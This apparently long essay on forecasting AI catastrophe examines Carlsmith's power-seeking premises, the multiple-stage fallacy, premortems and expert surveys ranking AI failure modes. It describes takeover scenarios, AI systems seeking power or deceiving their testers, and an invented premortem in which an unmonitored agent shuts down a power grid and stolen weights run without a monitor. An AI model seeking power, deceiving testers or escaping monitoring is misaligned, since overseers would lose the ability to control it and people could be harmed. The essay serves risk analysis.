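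These results are compatible with Tetlock's. His experts had to assign a probability to every branch, while the tournament's forecasters estimated only the final event and had been warned about the mistake that the Canadian scenarios produced. The course also combined stories with decision trees and general advice, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the stories contributed. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average and concerned events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office in Italy. We still don't know whether scenario training would help someone forecast an AI catastrophe decades ahead.

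### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster can break an argument into stages and estimate the probability of each, instead of telling one story. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for the danger that AI systems with the wrong aims take power from humanity by 2070. He was concerned with systems that make plans, understand how power over people could help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

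The table shows his estimates and those of a group of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) whom the company Good Judgment recruited to review the report. Each estimate assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters (median) | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
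| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

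Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. He expected that tests would reveal many unsafe systems and that fear of a backlash would discourage companies from releasing them. But a system might deceive its testers, or be so profitable that a company took the risk. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than the loss of all human power.

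He asked readers not to put much weight on the result of about 5%. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, in a short note that gave only the new total.

Reviewers disagreed far more widely. The 12 whose estimates are public put the overall probability anywhere from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Half gave 2% or less, and four gave more than 10%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned probabilities to the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%, as he explained in the Alignment Newsletter. That is close to Carlsmith's answer, but Shah used the same six premises, so any bias from the structure would affect both estimates.

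The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. Multiplying their figures for the first three by his for the last three gives about 10%. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to them on the sixth premise, which he regarded as largely a question of ethics. Someone could agree that humans would lose power and still deny that this would ruin the future.

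### Changing one premise

Carlsmith gets his total by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, so it changes in proportion to each probability. The table shows the total when one probability is changed and the other five stay at his 2021 estimates.

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 rises from 65% to 100% | 7.9% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 75% | 9.6% |
| Premise 5 rises from 40% to 95% | 12.2% |
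| Premise 5 falls from 40% to 5% | 0.6% |
| Premise 6 falls from 95% to 40% | 2.2% |

Changing the probability of one premise can't raise the total above about 13%, because the least likely premises already stand at 40% and can't go above 100%. It can, however, lower the total all the way to zero. A forecaster therefore needs high figures for all six premises to reach a large estimate, while one very low figure is enough to produce a tiny one. Thorstad's extremely low total came mainly from giving the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%.

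Changing the probability of one premise while keeping the rest fixed may also be a mistake. A reader in 2026 who thinks the first premise is close to settled might raise its probability to 100%. The probability of the third premise should probably rise too, because researchers will have less time to make such systems safe if they arrive decades before 2070. Soares told Carlsmith he would be much more optimistic if human-level AI came after 2070.

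### Donald Trump's six stages of doom

In a well-known failure of this kind of multiplication, the forecaster Nate Silver set out six "Stages of Doom" in 2015 that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. They included a period of "heightened scrutiny", when voters look harder at a candidate's weaknesses, and an "Endgame", in which party leaders might try to block the nomination. As Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* explains, Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied, which put his chance of winning the nomination at about 1.6%.

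Trump won the nomination. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that observers could have recognised him as a serious contender between July 2015 and January 2016, and that his nomination was nearly inevitable by early February. His win alone doesn't prove that a 2% forecast was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. NECSI's *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* gives better evidence against the reasoning by pointing out that Trump's rivals faced difficulties too. If each of the 17 main candidates had needed to survive six even-odds stages, their chances would have added up to only 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win.

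Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. It combines at least three separate errors.

Forecasters can underestimate a candidate's chances by failing to condition on earlier stages. If he survives the first two stages, the forecaster may have underestimated him, so his chances at the third should go up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate has a 30% chance of having solid support. With solid support, he has a 95% chance of surviving each stage, and with weak support, he has a 30% chance. Before the race begins, his chance of surviving any one stage is about 50%, as in Silver's forecast. But his chance of surviving all six is 22%, because a candidate with solid support will probably get through them all.

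Someone who conditioned correctly would give the six stages probabilities of roughly 50%, 67%, 83%, 91%, 94% and 95%. The later figures are high, even for such an uncertain race, because they apply only to a candidate who has already survived the earlier stages.

Treating optional stages as necessary makes a probability estimate too low. A candidate can lose an important early state and still win. Carlsmith acknowledged that a catastrophe might happen even if some of his premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. He therefore treated the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower limit and suggested adding a percentage point or two.

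The size of the correction depends on how often events could bypass a stage. If careless developers would still deploy unsafe systems in a third of the cases where Carlsmith's third premise is false, the chance of getting past that stage would rise from 40% to 60%. The total would then rise from 5.1% to 7.7%, assuming the later stages are equally likely by this route.

A careful person may avoid extreme probabilities and feel uncomfortable giving any stage of a scenario more than 90%. With six stages, that person's overall probability could never exceed 53%, however strong the evidence. An overall probability of 90% would require an average of more than 98% per stage. Dividing the same event into 12 stages would lower the limit to 28%.

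### Soares's case against the 5%

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares suspects that the number of stages largely determined Carlsmith's answer. He argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages, their totals will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between them.

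He tried the test on himself. For a version of the argument with three premises, he gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With six premises he got 69%, although he knew about the fallacy and was describing the same danger. He thought both results were too low.

Carlsmith anticipated this objection. An appendix to his report has a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplied together, these still give about 5%. That would be stronger evidence if he had done the shorter version first, or if someone else had done it, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his figures consistent.

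The appendix also restates the argument in positive terms, as the chance that humanity avoids the catastrophe. Soares objects that this version needs only one hopeful premise to be true, so ordinary caution now raises the chance of survival. He wants Carlsmith to consider a list of things that must all go right, which matches his own view that survival needs a long run of successes. His example requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these had chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%.

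Carlsmith replies, in notes beside Soares's comments, that this calculation depends on whether survival requires all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. He objects that Soares has treated optional stages as necessary. This is one of the errors in the multiple-stage fallacy, except that here it lowers the estimated chance of survival.

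Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about the world in ways that reformatting the argument would not settle. Soares thinks AI systems will rarely be able to cause $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so he considers a useful warning unlikely. He also doubts that governments would heed one, citing their failure to ban risky virus research after COVID-19. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling but points to the strong public reaction to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people, he would expect research bans and even threats of war against countries that kept building such systems. Soares agrees that a disaster on that scale might change minds but thinks such a disaster is improbable. Their answers to the fifth premise depend heavily on this dispute.

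Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism about conditioning. He was considering raising his estimate for the fifth premise, because a world that had already suffered $1 trillion of damage from power-seeking AI might be close to losing control altogether.

### When multiplying is the right thing to do

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the right answer if every stage is necessary and every estimate properly assumes that the earlier stages have happened. The multiple-stage fallacy is a mistake in choosing the stages or estimating their probabilities, so it is no reason to ignore stages that a path really has.

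Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. It would be foolish to give this a single moderate probability just to avoid multiplying. He thinks that arguments differ in how conjunctive they are, and that a good breakdown shows this without exaggerating it. If one underlying fact, such as Trump's skill as a campaigner, affects several stages, the forecaster should make it a stage of its own.

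This is harder for AI. Carlsmith suggests that several of his premises could be linked by a very rapid rise in AI abilities or a generally incompetent global response. But he sees little connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and when advanced AI arrives, so he thinks some of the uncertainties are separate.

In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith warns that leaving an argument whole can hide how many things have to happen. A reader of a good story can easily overlook this too, as the forecasters in Istanbul did. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends splitting an argument into stages for similar reasons. He had used the method to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, would work, and Yudkowsky had cited his estimate, along with Silver's forecast, as an example of the fallacy. Kaufman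 says that he wanted cryonics to work and that listing the stages made him think each of them through. Of Yudkowsky's two examples, only Silver's forecast has been clearly tested.

Linking possibilities with "or" can bias an estimate, just as linking them with "and" can. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. If a forecaster is unwilling to give any path less than 5%, ten independent paths will put the event's probability at 40% or more, even if most of them are close to impossible.

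A forecaster can look for these errors by estimating the final event directly and comparing the result with the product of the premises' probabilities. Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's report before he wrote *AI 2027*, assigned the six premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He may have corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy, which he was worried about, or included catastrophes that don't require all six premises.

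The superforecasters also gave a direct estimate of 1%, five times the product of their medians. Good Judgment's survey asked them whether their own two figures differed, but the gap between the group's figures doesn't prove a fallacy, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. Suppose three people each estimate two premises. The first gives 5% and 90%, the second gives 90% and 5%, and the third gives 5% to both. The median for each premise is 5%, so the product of the medians is 0.25%. But two of the three people have a product of 4.5%, so the median product is 4.5%, even though nobody has made a mistake. To detect the fallacy, an analyst has to compare each person's direct estimate with the product of that person's own premise estimates.

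## Whether premortems find failures that lists miss

In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. They write down possible causes, as cataloguers do, but they start from an event that they treat as real, as scenario writers do. They work without a given set of categories, which avoids some of the trouble that the pruned fault trees caused. Several experiments have found that premortems make people less confident in a plan. There is much less evidence that premortems uncover important dangers, and most of it comes from one experiment about a torpedo.

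### How a premortem works

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes these steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally be too tactful to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and the team keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
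5. After the session, the project manager goes through the reasons and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions, thinks many projects fail because people who see a weakness don't like to say so. If the leader asks what might go wrong, anyone who answers is criticising a colleague's plan. In a premortem, the leader tells the team to assume the project has already failed, so they are doing what they were asked when they explain why.

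In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for military planners. During the premortem, a man who had said nothing in the long meeting beforehand pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

A catalogue is unlikely to reveal something like this. It might have an entry for inadequate computing power, but only someone who knew the laptops could say they were too slow. A premortem could similarly help an AI company whose engineers privately doubt one of its safety tests. It is less likely to help with a failure that nobody in the company has noticed or can imagine.

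### The 30% claim

Advocates often say that a premortem makes people 30% better at identifying causes of failure. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which, according to Klein, found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

The study doesn't support the word "correctly". According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, people came up with about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. A team that would otherwise have thought of ten reasons might think of 13. The extra three could include the most dangerous failure or repeat the first ten in other words.

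The increase could come from either or both of two features of a premortem. People treat the failure as certain, and they look back on it from a later date. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could ask some people about a future event that is sure to happen and others about a past event that may or may not have happened. *The premortem* attributes the increase to certainty. If that is right, a leader could say "this plan is going to fail" without asking people to imagine themselves in the future.

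### Less confidence in the plan

In 2010, Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan. They asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under one of five conditions. *The premortem* reports that students who imagined the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. The cons-only group is the most useful comparison because those students also looked for faults, but without assuming the plan had failed.

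The experiment couldn't show whether the students had been overconfident in the plan, so their loss of confidence may not have been an improvement. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. That group may have fixed the plan's worst faults, or may have felt reassured after fixing minor ones.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar loss of confidence with a more familiar plan, in which a university responds to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Some of the 53 students imagined that the plan had failed completely (the premortem group), some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and some did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group differed in confidence from the students who did the unrelated task.

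In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did it in a group. They took this as a good sign, because groups that brainstorm together usually produce fewer different ideas than the same number of people working separately. But the experiment measured confidence in the plan and understanding of it, and did not measure the ideas people produced. It was also small enough that it could easily have missed a modest difference.

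### Blaming the weather

Premortems may also change which causes people think of. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball playoff or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some first imagined they had done badly and gave at least two reasons. Others imagined they had done well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything.

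The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, rather than their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

An AI company that ran a premortem on its own safety plan might likewise blame a reckless rival or a slow regulator and pass over its own weak tests. Those outside causes could be real, but the list would overstate their share of the danger. Gandhi's participants were explaining their own failures, so outside reviewers might be less inclined to shift the blame.

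Even when a team finds fault with its own plan, it may not change the part that matters. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams (68 people) that were spending a year making computer games. On average, each team found 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complicated, for instance because they had too many levels, but few teams simplified their games.

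### The torpedo experiment

Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, tested whether premortems lead to better ideas. The title's "black swans" are unprecedented risks that are hard to predict and could be catastrophic. According to *The premortem*, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers took part, in teams of four to six. The teams considered a plan to add a proximity fuse, which sets off a torpedo near its target, to one that had exploded only on contact. Some teams learned to run a premortem and others to brainstorm. Each then had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

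A panel of senior academics scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as "quality" risks, and the premortem teams found significantly more of them. These teams also proposed better changes to the plan.

The plan was based on a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks, so the panel could check the teams' answers against those risks. The premortem teams were better at identifying them. This is the best evidence that a premortem can find dangers that another method misses.

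This is still a single experiment, with 101 participants in teams of four to six, so only 17 to 25 teams, all working on the same plan. The answer key also doesn't identify a dominant path, because the problems that emerged in one project weren't necessarily the most likely ones beforehand. A project with a 60% chance of failing because of its fuse and a 5% chance of failing because of its battery may still fail because of the battery.

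The brainstorming teams also started without a prepared list of torpedo failures. Engineers who had worked through one might have done better than either group. None of the other experiments gave people a prepared list, so nobody has directly tested whether a premortem finds failures that a list misses. Researchers could test this by repeating the torpedo experiment with a third set of teams that used a prepared list.

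People who use premortems at work are more enthusiastic. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, examined 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, and strongly endorsed the method. An article from the Atlantic Council describes a team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon between 2002 and 2007. The team used premortems in a couple of dozen reviews and learned something new each time. That is encouraging, but it is a weak test, because the team would probably also have learned something new from a catalogue of 1,725 risks.

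### An invented premortem set in 2029

Suppose an AI company plans to have thousands of AI agents work for its customers while a second AI system monitors the agents. Staff will review whatever the monitor flags, and they can stop any agent. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it is 2029, the company followed the plan, and a catastrophe happened. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons it happened. When they pool their reasons, the list includes these three accounts.

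| Failure | How it led to catastrophe | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor didn't cover every agent | Researchers exempted their own agents to save time. One of these broke into the controls of a power grid and shut it down for three weeks in winter. | A growing share of agents work without a monitor |
| Staff reacted too late | The monitor flagged a customer who was designing a pathogen. The reviewers had a backlog and opened the alert two months later, after the customer had released it. | The oldest unread alert gets older every month |
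| Someone stole the model | Thieves copied the weights through a contractor's account. They ran the model without a monitor and used it to attack hospitals and water supplies. | Testers hired to break in manage to copy the weights |

The company could now revise its plan by ending the exemptions, limiting the backlog and restricting contractors' access. It could also assign someone to watch for each early sign. Klein says a premortem makes a team more alert to the first signs of trouble, and this team wouldn't have to wait until 2029 to learn that one of its accounts was starting to come true.

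In the third account, the monitoring system works as intended, so an analyst checking it part by part might miss the theft. A broad catalogue would probably include the theft, since attacks on AI systems are a familiar category, but it wouldn't mention the contractor's account. In this example, the premortem mainly adds details that make a known danger easier to watch for and prevent, rather than identifying a new kind of danger.

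The company still doesn't know which of the three paths carries the most risk. If six of the eight people in the room wrote down the backlog, it is easy to notice, perhaps because they deal with it every day, but it isn't necessarily the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

Even so, a premortem starts close to the question a forecaster needs to answer. A path's share of the risk is the chance that it was the cause, given that a catastrophe has happened, and the participants have already assumed the catastrophe. The leader could ask each of them to imagine 100 catastrophes and say how many resulted from each cause. Someone might answer 20 for the exemptions, 15 for the backlog, 40 for the theft and 25 for causes nobody had written down. But the participants would then be dividing catastrophes among the items on a list, with all the distortions that lists bring. Their answers also wouldn't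 show how likely a catastrophe is, because the theft could account for 40% of a large risk or a tiny one.

### What other players add

Participants in a premortem don't have to respond to each other's explanations. After the theft in the third account, a government might take over the company, or a rival might rush out its own model. Someone writing a scenario alone can think of such moves, and the AI Futures Project's test for policies encourages writers to do so, but the writer has to decide what every actor does. In a role-play, a different person decides for each actor and may do something the others neither expected nor wanted.

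*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin 2024) gives some reasons to expect this to help. Experts who write about AI from within one discipline tend to predict badly, partly because they consider only some of the relevant factors and overlook feedback between them. Surveys collect more opinions but don't reveal the reasons behind them. Novelists and screenwriters have to entertain and are under pressure to give AI a body, such as a robot's, which can distract audiences from less visible systems.

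Avin considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools for exploring the future of AI, as long as they are realistic, use data and combine different kinds of knowledge. This conclusion led directly to Intelligence Rising, a role-play exercise about the future of AI. Because Avin reached the conclusion before the exercise existed, it is not evidence that the exercise works.

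Cyberattacks occurred in all of the AI Futures Project's games, but most readers of a risk catalogue would already know about that danger. The lie detector that led to a coup in Kokotajlo's war game is a better example of what role-play can add, because a lie detector would hardly stand out on a list of dangers.

Where a game starts and who plays it also affect what the players can discover. The AI Futures Project's games begin after the theft of an American AI model, so players can explore what follows from the theft but not whether some other failure would have come first. Avin warns that group studies become unmanageable with a very broad set of participants but can produce a partial view with too narrow a set. If all the players work on AI policy, for example, they may all overlook the same weakness in a power grid.

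A game also collects failures more slowly, because it takes hours to follow one course of events, while a premortem gathers many possible failures at once. A company could do both in a day by holding the premortem in the morning and starting an afternoon game from one of the reasons for failure it produced.

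## Whether experts can rank AI failure modes

A company whose premortem identifies three plausible paths to catastrophe still has to decide which one to guard against first. It could ask experts on AI risk. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have asked experts different versions of that question, and no failure mode has clearly ranked first.

### Three rounds and 24 risks

The largest attempt is a Delphi study of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues, in which the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. The study ran three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The experts came from 37 countries, and each had worked on AI risk for at least two years or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on it.

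For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. For deaths and injuries, the levels are:

1. negligible: minor injuries at most
2. minor: worse injuries but no deaths
3. substantial: 1 to 99 casualties
4. severe: up to a million deaths
5. catastrophic: more than a million deaths

Nine other kinds of harm each have their own five levels. For example, a financial loss is catastrophic at $100 billion or more, and the top level for privacy is a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy. The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as they are, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

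The 24 risks are the subdomains of the MIT repository. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 rated lack of transparency but 34 rated environmental harm. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity among the 18 to which experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
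|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how far each average might move with a different sample of similar experts. They don't allow for the chance that such experts are wrong as a group.

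The ranking changes with the policy assumption. With pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) join the first three rows above 10%, while competitive dynamics drops to 7%. Saeri and colleagues can't say whether the experts thought races would be easier to restrain or whether the higher figures fell more because they started higher. They described the mitigations in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

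### How little separates the leaders

The five mean severities differ by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. The two highest chances of catastrophe differ by half a percentage point, while the intervals around them are 10 to 12 points wide. Even the intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap. Experts gave all 24 risks a chance above 5%, so the largest chance is at most about four times the smallest. By comparison, the average critical tile on the Space Shuttle carried about 32 times the risk of the average tile elsewhere.

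The top five risks also depend on the measure. Mean severity averages all five levels, so a risk can score highly with little chance of catastrophe. Suppose experts give one risk a 30% chance of catastrophic harm and a 70% chance of substantial harm. They give another a 60% chance of severe harm and a 40% chance of substantial harm. Both have a mean severity of 3.6, but the experts give the second no chance of catastrophe.

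Something similar probably explains why false information is in the table. The experts gave AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals that conflict with human goals, about a 17% chance of catastrophe, and governance failure about 14%. Both figures are higher than the one for false information, yet neither risk is among the five most severe.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* confused the two measures, reporting that the five risks "stood out with higher probabilities". It also opened with a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, but a risk can reach the catastrophic level without killing anyone, through large enough losses of money or privacy.

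All the experts in the same study also saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most, which produced a different ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%. If every expert had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one, so experts chose the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but 20th by severity.

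The experts weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because this question was about harm in general rather than catastrophe, and respondents could choose risks outside their own field.

### The world or the format

The ranking may be flat because the danger really is spread across many failure modes. One general-purpose AI model could help with a cyberattack, a weapon and a propaganda campaign, so the risks that depend on such models could well be similar in size. In that case, a forecaster would learn more by studying what those risks share than by trying to rank them.

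But the format could also have flattened the ranking, partly because the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon fits under dangerous capabilities and also under weapons and cyberattacks, so the two highest figures may largely cover the same disasters. Competitive dynamics is a cause rather than a harm, so if a race led a company to release an unsafe system, the resulting disaster would usually fit another category as well.

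The severity scale may also have made the ratings of very different risks more similar. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, experts had to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest level it reached for any of them, so a risk counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level for just one of the ten kinds. One expert thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. That is $100 billion over five years, which would put biased hiring and lending software on the same level as a pandemic that kills a million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent.

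Partition dependence could have had a similar effect. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might give each level 20, and the two highest figures in the table are close to 20%. Suppose each expert's answer is a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on what the expert believes and 40% on an equal split. An expert who believes the chance of catastrophe is 1% would then answer about 9%, and one who believes it is 10% would answer 14%, so a tenfold difference in belief would produce less than a twofold difference in answers.

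The choice of raters may also matter. People often specialise in a risk because it worries them, and in this study specialists in each risk rated it. If they all overstated their own risk, every rating would rise and the gaps between ratings could narrow. Only a fifth of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form, so worried people may have been more likely to take part.

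The study cannot show how much of the flatness in the ratings reflects the risks themselves and how much results from the rating format. Researchers could test this by having the same experts rate every risk, with half of the experts using a different severity scale.

Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how likely it is that at least one of the 24 catastrophes will happen, so there is no total from which to calculate any one risk's share. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the separate figures, because the categories overlap and the risks may interact.

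Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, points out that the nuclear and aviation industries would regard a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable. That is a reason to work on many of the risks at once, however experts rank them, though an organisation with enough staff for only three would still have to choose which ones.

### The persuasion tournament's lower figures

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced far lower estimates. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and try to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01%, the superforecasters' median, to 0.35%.

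The tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths instead of one million. As a rough illustration, suppose that each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster four times less likely. A disaster on the tournament's scale would then be about 56 times less likely, and 21.5% would fall to about 0.4%, which is close to the tournament's upper figure. To reach the superforecasters' 0.01%, each tenfold increase would have to make a disaster about 14 times less likely. The difference in thresholds could therefore explain much of the gap, but it explains the superforecasters' figure less easily.

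The Delphi study also differs from the tournament in counting financial losses and lost freedoms as well as deaths. The tournament's forecasters made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The tournament also shows that changing the threshold from catastrophe to extinction can reverse a ranking. The superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%, but they thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction.

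Superforecasters and AI experts also disagreed about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, with median estimates of 0.38% and 3% respectively. Their records so far don't settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that now have answers. On those questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

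However, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about how much carbon dioxide a technology would capture from the air in 2024. The experts expected 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields but were closer to the truth in only one. Across all participants, accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

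### Dividing one catastrophe among scenarios

An expert who rates 24 risks separately never has to say which of them would be to blame for a catastrophe. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked about this more directly in a survey that they ran in 2020 and published in 2021. They told researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% among five scenarios and a catch-all category. Of the 135 people they approached, 75 replied. The scenarios were:

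- one hostile AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world
- many AI systems that learned to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are powerful enough
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future
- developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans
- someone deliberately misuses AI

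Like the Delphi study, the survey produced a flat ranking. The median for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the means were between 15% and 18%. With six options, an equal share would be 16.7%.

Few of the researchers divided the risk evenly. Almost two-thirds gave at least three of the scenarios 10% or less, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. Estimates for the hostile takeover differed from the mean by an average of 13 percentage points. If the researchers had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different answer, the figure would have been about 28, so they were almost halfway to complete polarisation. They weren't confident either, with a median self-rated certainty of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

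A flat average can therefore come from people who each think the risk is uneven but disagree about where most of it lies. This could also be true of the Delphi study, where Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how many points to give the catastrophic level.

The ranking also depends on how the survey divided the possibilities. The first three scenarios all involve AI systems with the wrong goals, and the median researcher gave them a combined 50%. If the survey had combined them into one scenario, that scenario would probably have ranked clearly first.

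The catch-all branch got the largest median in the survey, 20%, whereas people in the car experiment neglected it. Some of the researchers described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in public. The survey is now old, and opinions in the field had already shifted before it was done. Of those who replied, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the hostile takeover since their first year in the field.

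### Questions that would change a forecast

Experts who can't agree on how much each path adds to the risk may still be able to say what would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person to name events that would greatly change their estimate, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts with today's estimate, branches on whether each event happens, and shows the revised estimate at the end of each branch.

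The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much the answer would change a person's forecast on average, given how likely each answer is. They expressed it as the share of the person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove:

share removed = [H(now) − P(yes) × H(if yes) − P(no) × H(if no)] / H(now)

Here H is a standard measure of uncertainty. It is zero for a forecast of 0% or 100% and highest for a forecast of 50%.

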